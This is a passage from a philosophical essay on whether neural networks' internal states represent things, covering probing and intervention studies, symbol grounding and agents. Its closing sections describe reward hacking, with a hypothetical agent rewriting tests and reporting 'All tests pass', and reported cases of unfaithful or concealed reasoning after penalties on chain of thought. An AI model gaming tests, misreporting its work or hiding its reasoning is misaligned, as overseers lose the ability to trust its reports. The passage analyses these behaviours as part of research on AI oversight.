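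*Representation Without Control* (2026) describes readable but idle states as possibly "epiphenomenal", meaning that they do not affect what the model does. A probe for such a state could still be a good lie detector, because a detector only needs the information to be present. But the state would be evidence of the truth for whoever runs the detector, as tree rings are evidence of a tree's age for a forester.

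### Boards that nobody showed the network

The first well-known success for interventions came from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board. Kniazev and Fijalkow recount in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) that the network still developed states from which a probe could identify what was on each square. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

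*MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the earlier intervention on new networks. The researchers add γw to the activations at each layer, where w is the list of probe weights for a certain disc on a certain square and γ sets the strength of the edit. This can turn a disc over or, with the weights for an empty square, remove it. They then check whether the network's predicted moves are legal on the edited board. The edits steered the predictions, and probes from one version of the game worked nearly as well on another version as that version's own probes.

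The network did not need to distinguish black from white, because the same rules apply to both colours and only whose turn it is matters. The researchers' first labels described the board correctly but divided it up differently from the network. This is a common difficulty with probes, since the labels are a guess about what a state represents, and a probe can do quite well with a poor guess.

Kniazev and Fijalkow found a clearer example in Sudoku, where each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit once. They trained a transformer on 2.7 million puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new ones. Probes for the digit in a particular cell were right only about 80% of the time, but probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a certain digit were perfect in the middle layers. Dividing the puzzle this way suits the task, because a 7 can go in a cell only if its row, column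 and box don't already have one.

Kniazev and Fijalkow then took 300 positions in which the network was about to place a digit in a cell, and edited the activations as if that digit were already present in the cell's row, column and box. The network's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. Damage to the activations could also have caused this, but when the edit was to the third or fourth layer, the new prediction was a valid move about three-quarters of the time. That suggests the edit left the network's representation of the rest of the board intact.

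### Texas, Sacramento and a rabbit

Anthropic has done similar experiments on a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model an incomplete statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it output "Austin". The model might have derived Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

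The researchers first built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and labelled some of them by looking at texts in which they were active. They then tested these labels by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. They also found a group of features for California using a similar question about Oakland. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the Dallas question, the model answered "Sacramento".

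This result is harder to explain as damage than a mere change of answer would be. The California features came from a different question, and the model's later stages combined them with the request for a capital as one would expect from their label. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time, so the model used its Texas state but did not depend entirely on it. They warn that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to report.

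They also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". Suppressing these features there and adding one for "green" changed the probabilities for the last word, but the same edit elsewhere in the line had no effect. Like the robot's entry for thunder that has not yet arrived, the "rabbit" state was about something that could not have caused it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

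### A curved ruler for lines of text

A language model receives only a series of tokens and cannot see how much room is left on a line, but it can learn to break lines at the right places. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, lines can hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word needs 10, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line.

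A linear probe estimated the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. But Gurnee and colleagues deny this shows that the model places the counts along a straight scale. When they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a curve that twisted through six dimensions. A straight scale would need either a very large range of values or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. By bending the scale, the model can keep 150 counts distinguishable within a limited range.

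The curve also makes it easy to compare two lengths. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, so the match is closest when the line is nearly full. Someone using a slide rule similarly gets a result by sliding one scale along another. A single head would respond about the same with 5 and 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

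When Gurnee and colleagues then deleted the six dimensions, the model's predictions changed greatly only where the next token should have been a line break. Replacing the average activations for 42 characters with those for another count changed whether the model broke the line. So something inside the model uses this scale, and how it does so determines which of the many relations between points on the curve matter.

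The model can also get a line's length wrong. In files that record changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark where to start counting. When the researchers put "@@" into ordinary text without changing the line's length, heads that normally look back to the previous line break also looked at "@@". This disrupted the model's prediction of a new line, which had previously had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and several of the most disruptive were code symbols. The model's response to "@@" suits the cases that shaped it but causes errors in others, like the frog's snap at a pellet.

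Gurnee and colleagues report that their first attempts with probes made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They found the right ones after looking at features they had not defined in advance.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of this work on models anyone can download. It wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of up to 150 characters and fitted probes at every layer of seven models. The best R² for each model ranged from 0.36 for GPT-2 to 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B. The averages again formed smooth curves in the stronger models, but the layer where the count was easiest to read came later than in Anthropic's study and was never one of the first two.

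T-Tech didn't intervene on the activations, so it replicated the finding that the scale exists but not the finding that the model uses it. Its figures also show that how well an outsider can read the count from a model can differ from how well the model uses it. The count could be read from the small model Pythia-160m with a best R² of 0.74, and that model predicted 36% of line breaks correctly. The larger Pythia-410m had a slightly lower R² of 0.72 but predicted 64% correctly.

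### Content without a decoder

All these experiments begin with labels that people supply. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, asks whether the relations inside a network can fix what its parts represent without an external decoder. Consciousness motivates the question. A string of bits can be a photograph or a piece of music, depending on the program that opens it. But if experience depends only on the brain, the brain state of someone seeing a red square can't equally well be an experience of a green triangle.

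Lässig measures ambiguity as the conditional entropy H(I|R), the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation I once we know the representation R. If R could stand for any of the ten digits with equal probability, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If R leaves only one possible interpretation, the uncertainty is zero.

The experiments used networks that classify images of handwritten digits. Each network has ten output neurons, one for each digit, and each output neuron has 50 incoming connections of different strengths. Lässig shuffled the output neurons and tried to work out which was which. He calculated how similar each pair's patterns of connection strengths were and put the results in a ten-by-ten table. He averaged the tables of five networks whose labels he knew, then compared a new network's table with this average for all 3,628,800 possible orders of its output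 neurons. He took the labels from the order that matched most closely.

The method identified every output neuron in networks trained with "dropout", which randomly switches off some neurons during training. It identified 38% in networks with standard training and 12% in untrained networks, where guessing would give 10%. By Lässig's formula, 38% accuracy leaves at most about 2.9 of the original 3.3 bits of uncertainty. In a second experiment, a trained decoder estimated how far each input neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image, with an R² of up to 0.84. This distance doesn't fully specify a pixel's position, since pixels at the left and right edges can be equally far from the centre.

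Lässig partly escapes Newman's objection that any collection with enough members can be given any structure. He chose the relation in advance, so nobody can invent a new one to produce a match. In the dropout networks, the relation is also irregular enough to single out one ordering of the neurons. With only two neurons, the method did no better than chance, because similarity is symmetric and so cannot show which neuron is which.

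But the connection between neurons and digits still comes from outside the network. If someone had swapped the labels "3" and "8" in all five reference networks, the method would have found the same match and called every new network's neuron for threes an "8". The internal relations show that this neuron occupies the same place in its network as certain neurons do in others, but not that the place has anything to do with threes. Lässig, charged with using an external decoder, replies that his methods discover structure and don't impose it. He is right about the structure, but someone had to attach the labels.

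He acknowledges that he actually measures H(I|R,C), where C is the context, including the type of network and its training data. He hopes a universal decoder could infer the context too, and reports that one decoder distinguished networks trained on digits from networks trained on pictures of clothing with 99.8% accuracy. But that decoder also learned from networks that people had labelled by dataset.

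The results raise a second doubt. The networks with and without dropout classified digits almost equally well, but the method identified 100% of the output neurons in one group and 38% in the other. If what a neuron represents depends on what it does for the network and its users, the method seems to measure something else. Nothing in the network compares the connection strengths of its output neurons as Lässig does.

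### The taxi network

Relations that a network does use are easier to find in a study of New York taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SW". Some networks learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes with random variation, and others from random walks.

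All of the models did well on the usual tests. Nearly every predicted move was legal, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. But Vafa and colleagues argued that legal moves are weak evidence of a map. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random would almost always make a legal move, although it keeps no record of the board.

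They therefore tested whether a network allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to Manhattan.

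The researchers also tested detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen move with the legal move it ranked lowest. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route network's journeys were valid. This fell to 66% when each move had a 1% chance of a detour, and to 6% when the chance was 10%. The random-walk network was much more robust, but only 51% of its journeys were valid when the chance was 75%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

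Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. By comparing the network's activations with these averages, they identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections they tested.

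They then "teleported" the taxi. In each of 200 tests, the taxi was one move from its destination, and they edited the activations to put it at another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. The network chose the right move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% for edits towards random intersections and 0% without an edit. Edits along directions from a linear probe worked at most 59% of the time. This fits the earlier point about the two-number network, that the best direction for reading a state may not be the one the network uses.

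The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a "goal compass", a part of its activations that gives the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of journeys that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random part of the same size left that share at 94%.

The network sometimes makes illegal moves because it loses track of the taxi's position. The directions for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak, another intersection's signal can become stronger. The network may then produce a move that would be legal there but not at the true position. Confusing two intersections is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for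 the correct position after every move, success under detours rose from 63% to 72%. This modest improvement depended on the researchers knowing where the taxi was.

Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes like those in the earlier test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, both routes led to activations for the correct intersection. So Vafa and colleagues were probably wrong to infer from the random-walk network's incoherent routes that it had an incoherent map. But their conclusion still seems right for the networks that learned from shortest routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the intersections.

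### Ramsey's demand

The philosopher William Ramsey argued that a state counts as a representation only if it functions as a representation and not merely as a cause. Causal interventions don't establish this by themselves, since removing a domino also changes what happens to the next one.

The random-walk taxi network is the strongest case so far, because the researchers know its whole world and can test thousands of its states. The right move from an intersection depends on the destination, so the signal for that intersection isn't simply a trigger for a particular move. Tests covered 4,202 intersections, and for 94% of them the network chose the move that would be right from the new position in more than half of the cases. If we know which position a signal stands for, we can predict its effects in combination with different destinations. This also helps explain the network's mistakes,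 because a move that is illegal at the true intersection may be legal at the one the network has confused with it.

But a list of instructions could produce the same behaviour. The network might have stored which way to go for each combination of position and destination. There are about 21 million such combinations, and the network has 1.5 billion adjustable settings, so we can't rule this out for lack of storage. The goal compass is better evidence against it. The researchers could remove the network's ability to head towards a destination and leave its ability to make legal moves intact, which we wouldn't expect if there were only one long list.

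To use its states as a map, the network also has to use relations between them. Beckmann and colleagues added the signal for one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. For 77% of the streets they tested, it was the correct next intersection. In another experiment, they erased the network's record of past positions on journeys of 27 to 34 moves, and their accuracy in identifying its current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. So the network seems to compute its position from where it was and how it moved. Its states then include a counterpart of the relation "one move north of", which it depends on to track its position. This is what Shea means by exploiting a structural relation. It satisfies Ramsey's demand better than the teleportation results do, since states that worked like signposts, one at each corner, could explain those results.

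An even better test would change a street in the network's internal map. If researchers could edit the network so that a move north from one intersection produced the signal for a different intersection than before, its later moves should fit the altered city rather than Manhattan.

The case for the geographical layout is weaker, although it looks most like a map to us. A probe can read latitude and longitude from the signals for intersections with an R² of 0.99, but Beckmann and colleagues don't show that the network uses these coordinates. A probe reached about 0.5 even in an untrained network with the same design. Like y in the two-number network, the coordinates can be read by researchers but have no known use inside the network.

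Ramsey's demand also leaves open what the states represent. The network was trained only on strings of directions, so a board game whose squares were connected like Manhattan's intersections could have produced the same training data. The experiments give good reason to think that the network uses some of its states as positions on a map, but not that the map represents Manhattan for the network as well as for the researchers.

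## Whether language models and agents borrow their meanings from people

Suppose one laboratory trains a network on Manhattan taxi routes, another trains one on a board game whose squares connect in the same way as Manhattan's street corners, and the two networks end up with identical parameters. If one network's states represent street corners and the other's represent squares, something outside the networks must account for the difference.

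Many philosophers accept differences of this kind between people. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The people there call it "water", and their word refers to XYZ even if nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, considers what this view, called externalism, implies for AI. He wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running list of what a system takes to be true and what it aims at. If externalism is right, someone who knew every number inside a system but nothing about its surroundings could not complete the log.

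Chalmers suggests telling the interpreter about the surroundings, or settling for "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system. The two networks have the same narrow content, perhaps something like "a place from which a move north leads to that other place". Only their wider content could include Manhattan. A language model learns mostly from text, so its wider content might include only words. Chalmers calls this question tricky, but he thinks such models can at least represent the structure of the world outside language.

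### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 Stevan Harnad called a version of this puzzle the symbol grounding problem. He imagined a system that knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters it looks up leads only to more characters, never to anything they stand for. A person who already knows about horses could attach that knowledge to the right entry. Without such a person, Harnad thought, the symbols in a computer would mean nothing.

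His own remedy was to connect a machine's symbols with states produced by its senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that this only connects one representation with another. Linking the word "horse" to an inner image doesn't explain what makes the word about horses until we know what makes the image about horses.

Language models compute with lists of numbers, which are less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols because words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed the language model GPT-3 a few colour words paired with the numerical codes that screens use for colours, and it then produced good codes for other colour words. So the model had learned something about how colours are related. But Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Newman that sharing a structure with colours isn't enough to make the numbers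 about colours.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with a story that *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* retells. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus does not know what to send.

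The story now looks wrong as a prediction about performance. Today's models give sensible advice about bears and sticks because people have written so much about both. But Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argued that a system trained only on text could not learn this relation. Good advice doesn't refute that argument, because the octopus might also have given good advice if it had listened for longer.

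Sellars's account suggests a different diagnosis. The octopus presumably has inner maps of the sea floor, which it uses to find crabs. The clicks on the cable have no place on those maps, and the octopus will hunt in the same way whatever it sends to A. If certain clicks meant that A was about to throw fish into the water, and the octopus swam up when it heard them, those clicks would represent something for the octopus.

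### Names with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a system's words can refer to a thing the system has never encountered. They adapt Putnam's example of the artistic ant. Some ants at a picnic happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a logic student called Luke sends the same words in a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have not said anything about anyone.

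Luke has never met Peano and knows nothing true about him that would distinguish him from Gödel. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still be wrong when she calls an elm a beech, because by "beech" she means whatever the experts mean. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the text a model learns from has a similar history, since it consists of words that people used to refer to things. The model's "Peano" may therefore refer to Peano for the same reason Luke's does.

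Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. Their argument works only if a model belongs to the speech community in the relevant sense, which may require intending, at least implicitly, to use "Peano" for whomever other people use it for. They leave open whether a model can intend this, and warn against demanding more of models than of small children, who refer to things without any theory of reference. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, required an intention to defer to others. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, find a similar requirement in Putnam and call for experiments to test whether models meet it.

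In one such experiment, researchers might tell a model that, according to botanists, the tree it has been calling a beech is a hornbeam. A speaker who defers to experts will say that she was wrong before, not that the word has changed its meaning. The researchers would also need to check how the model responds when the correction comes from someone who obviously knows nothing about trees. If it accepts that correction just as readily, it is being agreeable rather than deferring to experts.

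Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to exchange messages, and eventually sends "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. This is good evidence that reference doesn't require sight or touch. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy has a living body and wants to get out, and that desire may be part of why we take his messages seriously.

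Even if a model's words do inherit their reference from people, it doesn't follow that someone outside the model has to interpret them. Most people know of enriched uranium only through others, but, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, their thoughts about it don't need an interpreter. In the terms used for maps, content can be derived without being parasitic. But inherited reference doesn't show that an interpreter is unnecessary, either. The name on a photocopied page about Peano also has the right history, but the photocopier doesn't use the name for anything.

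### Libraries, librarians and Marion Starlight

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view "bibliotechnism" in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* If the view is right, a model's text has meaning only derivatively, as a photocopy does. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and gets copied, the copy is still about Shakespeare, because its marks depend on marks that somebody wrote.

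Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, and Lederman and Mahowald think the library view can account for this apparent difficulty. They describe a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another, so that "Shakespeare was born in 1564" might become "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is new and false but still meaningful, and both its words and its grammatical form come from people's sentences.

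Grammar alone doesn't make a sentence meaningful, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose that whether a model's output is intelligible depends on whether its training text is. A program that picked words at random would not produce meaningful sentences, even if its words occasionally matched those of a meaningful sentence.

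Their harder case is a name the model makes up. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts under the new name, while they tried to guess who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

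Defenders of the library view can look for human intentions elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- **The people who rated the model's answers during training.** Models without such training could probably play the game nearly as well.
- **The model's makers.** They might intend its words to have meaning, as a thermometer's maker intends any reading to be a temperature, even one nobody has thought of. But another team might build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model could name Robespierre.
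- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A random process might produce the same prompt by chance, and the reply would be just as good.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but a reader can also make sense of words that the wind has blown into the sand, which refer to nobody.

They prefer a simpler explanation, that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so the game is evidence that the model has them. They accept that someone who rejects interpretationism could speak more cautiously of inner representational states, which is all Sellars's account needs.

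The description doesn't fit Robespierre perfectly. The model also credited Starlight with a famous pamphlet on the rights of the third estate, and the most famous one was by Emmanuel Sieyès, who outlived the Terror. If the name refers to Robespierre, this clue is at best misleading, but if it refers to whoever fits all the clues, it may refer to nobody. We can't use the reader's guess to choose between these possibilities, because then the name would mean whatever the reader thinks it means. We could use evidence from inside the network instead. If a state for Robespierre was active while the model wrote the clues, and replacing it with one for Danton made the later clues fit Danton, the name would have a use in the model that doesn't depend on any reader.

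### What training adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Dretske and Millikan, think that a state needs a function before it can be mistaken. A language model's first function is to predict the next word, and a prediction is correct if it matches the text. If a model is learning from Luke's article, which says "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", it makes a mistake if it predicts "Gödel" instead of "Peano". So prediction alone doesn't seem to give the model's states the function of getting things right about logicians.

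Later training may give a model a standard of correctness outside language. Companies commonly ask people to rank a model's answers by qualities that include truthfulness, then adjust the model to produce answers those people would rank highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the model the further function of producing answers that fit the facts, so that a false answer is a failure to perform that function. They suggest, more tentatively, that a prompt can set a similar standard for a single task, and that a model which learns a board game from lists of moves may acquire states with the function of tracking the game.

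One difficulty is that raters reward what they believe. If they all think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and mark down any answer that denies it, the training favours a falsehood. We could say that the model's function is to tell the truth and that raters sometimes interfere with it, or that its function is to please them. The same question arose with the frog's detector. Training on tasks that a program can check, such as whether a piece of software runs, removes the raters' opinions, but the model's output can still pass the check without doing the job.

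Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also implies that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to continue these recordings would contain far more information about how the world looks and feels than a language model does, but it would still only be predicting recordings. They also discuss SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the apple arrived, so in their view the robot's success did nothing to ground the model's words. An agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room has a better claim to grounding. It learned that a certain object was a "dax" and got a reward only if it then picked up the right one.

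### Sellars's list applied to three systems

Sellars thought that a self-sufficient system has connected abilities to perceive, infer, remember, want and act. One network can be part of very different systems. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, can answer a single question, such as how to drive from Urbana to Chicago. A model of this kind can also run as an agent, for example one that maintains a shop's website by running commands and keeping a file of notes. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes the model controlling Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, as it learns to step on a rubbish bin's pedal and throw away drink cans.

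| | Answering one prompt | Agent with tools and notes | Robot with a map or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Only the user's text | Results of its own commands | Its surroundings and its own position |
| Inferring | Yes | Yes, over many steps | Yes |
| Remembering | What it learned in training, and the text so far | Also the notes it has written | Also a map it may be able to correct |
| Wanting | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
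| Acting | Words only | Changes to files and web pages | Movement |

**Perceiving.** The model answering one prompt would receive the same input whether or not a flood had closed the road to Chicago this morning. The history of the word "Chicago" connects it with the city, but not with what is happening there now. The agent also receives only text, in the form of error messages and file contents. But when it requests the shop's payment page and gets an error message, the present condition of the page has caused that message.

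Language models are strongest at inference, where Sellars's animals were weakest. Unlike a rat, a language model can state a general rule and reason from it. Mandelkern and Linzen remark that language models deal mainly in connections between words, so they are more likely to have difficulty connecting words with things.

**Remembering.** Chalmers distinguishes beliefs a person has even when asleep from judgments she is making at the moment. In a network, the first kind would be in the weights and the second in the activations. A model answering one prompt has both, but it may keep nothing from the conversation. If it sends the driver south, it will get no feedback on whether that was right. But the agent can write "the payment page fails on Sundays" in its notes and use the line a week later.

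**Acting.** Words can be actions, and a driver who follows the model's directions does go somewhere, but her journey doesn't affect the model's next input unless she comes back and reports a problem. An agent's actions do affect its next input. When it deletes the wrong file, for example, its next command fails. A single answer lacks this connection between the items on Sellars's list, however well the model does on each of them separately.

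Before trying the real bin, the robot Argon builds a simulated copy and practises on that. Suppose the simulated pedal is three centimetres too far to the left. The robot's foot comes down beside the real pedal, the lid stays shut, and the camera shows this. The simulated bin has misrepresented the real one, and the robot has failed, whether or not an engineer ever looks at the simulation. Brooks opposed such models with the slogan "the world is its own best model". Müller notes that it was unclear whether Brooks wanted to ground representations in the physical world or to get rid of them. Argon uses a representation and also checks it against the real bin.

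A driverless car with a stored street map is like the rocket, since its map can have derived content without being parasitic. But it matters whether the car can correct the map itself when its cameras detect an unmapped no-entry sign on a street that has become one-way. If it can, it does what Sellars's robot did with its tape, but if it has to wait for the company to send a new map, part of its remembering happens at the company.

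Before we ask whether Gemini 4 Argon represents the world for itself, we have to say which system we mean. A file of its settings on a disk is inert, like a reel of tape on a shelf. The same settings can be part of a system that only answers one question or of a robot that steps on a pedal.

### Whether a trained objective is a want

Training gives a network an objective, such as a lower error or a higher reward. Chalmers would count much simpler things as having goals. In his generalized sense, a thermostat set to 70 degrees aims at a room temperature of 70 degrees. He also mentions a common test, which is roughly that a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome were its beliefs true. The website agent seems to pass this test, because it tries another repair to the payment page if the first one fails and stops when the page works.

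The goal can be the agent's own even though the shopkeeper chose it, just as a taxi driver herself wants to reach the address her passenger gave her. A better objection is that the driver has her own reason to get there, since she needs the fare to pay her rent. The agent has no reason beyond the instruction. If the shopkeeper had asked it to take the payment page down, the same model would probably have worked at that just as persistently, and the agent is no worse off if the page stays broken.

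The training objective also need not be one of the model's goals. Natural selection favoured rabbits that left many offspring, but a rabbit at a berry bush wants berries. Similarly, a reward may explain a model's behaviour even if the model neither represents the reward nor aims at it. The objective is evidence about the model's goals, but we still have to look at the model's behaviour to find out what they are.

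Some of a model's tendencies last from one instruction to the next. Training with human feedback often includes requests for help with building a bomb, and a model that has learned to refuse them will refuse even when the user wants it to comply. This tendency is a better candidate for a want of the model's own than a task given in a prompt, but it doesn't show that anything matters to the model. The agent and the robot have wants in the weak sense in which the rocket does, but we have no good evidence that they have them in the stronger sense, which requires that things can go well or badly for the system.

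The two differ most clearly when a model gets a high score without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the website agent has to repair some software until it passes a set of tests, and it rewrites the tests instead of fixing the software. The shopkeeper wanted working software, but the agent's behaviour suggests that it was aiming to get the tests to pass. She might check this by reading what it wrote while it was working.

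### A tape with two readers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next word, so the text resembles the tape of Sellars's robot. An agent's notes serve the same purpose over days or weeks. But the reasoning and the notes are in English, and the people who supervise the model can read them too.

The two readers may use different modes of projection. After rewriting the tests, the agent might write "All tests pass" in its notes. The shopkeeper takes this to mean that her website works. When the agent reads the line the next day, it goes on to another job, so for the agent the line only closes the task. The shopkeeper is like an engineer whose manual gives the wrong meaning for one of the robot's marks, but her mistake is harder to notice because she reads the notes as ordinary English, which gives her the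 right meaning for nearly everything else.

Chalmers hoped that written reasoning might serve as a ready-made thought log, since it already consists of sentences. But he concludes that it is often unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents what the model is doing, and very likely incomplete. In one test from a 2023 study he cites, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" for a new question too, and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

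Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a more troubling case. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

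If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

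This is like punishing Sellars's robot for printing "::" until it learns to take shelter from lightning without printing anything. The robot would still need a state that responded to the flash and started the motors, but that state would no longer be on the tape. In a language model, the corresponding state can be in the activations. At the start of Google's run, a supervisor who found no mention of a hack had fairly good grounds for thinking there wasn't one. By the end, finding no mention gave her much weaker grounds, although the words still meant the same in English.

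A model may also be able to control its written reasoning without such training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than any current model on a test of this ability. The more freely a model can vary the wording and still solve the problem, the less a human reader can learn from the wording about how the model solved it.

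Notes in a file are somewhat safer to rely on than reasoning within a single answer. While a model is writing an answer, its later steps can draw on the activations from earlier words as well as the words themselves, so it can use information it never wrote down. When the agent starts again the next morning with only its notes, those activations are gone. Anything it carries over from the previous day has to be in the files, which the shopkeeper can also read.

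She can also test how the agent reads the notes. Suppose they say that the payment page fails on Sundays, and she changes "Sundays" to "Mondays". If the agent then checks the page on Mondays, it is using the word much as she does. If it still checks on Sundays, it must be getting the day from somewhere else. If it stops checking the page, the line had some other use for the agent, which she could not have learned from the English.
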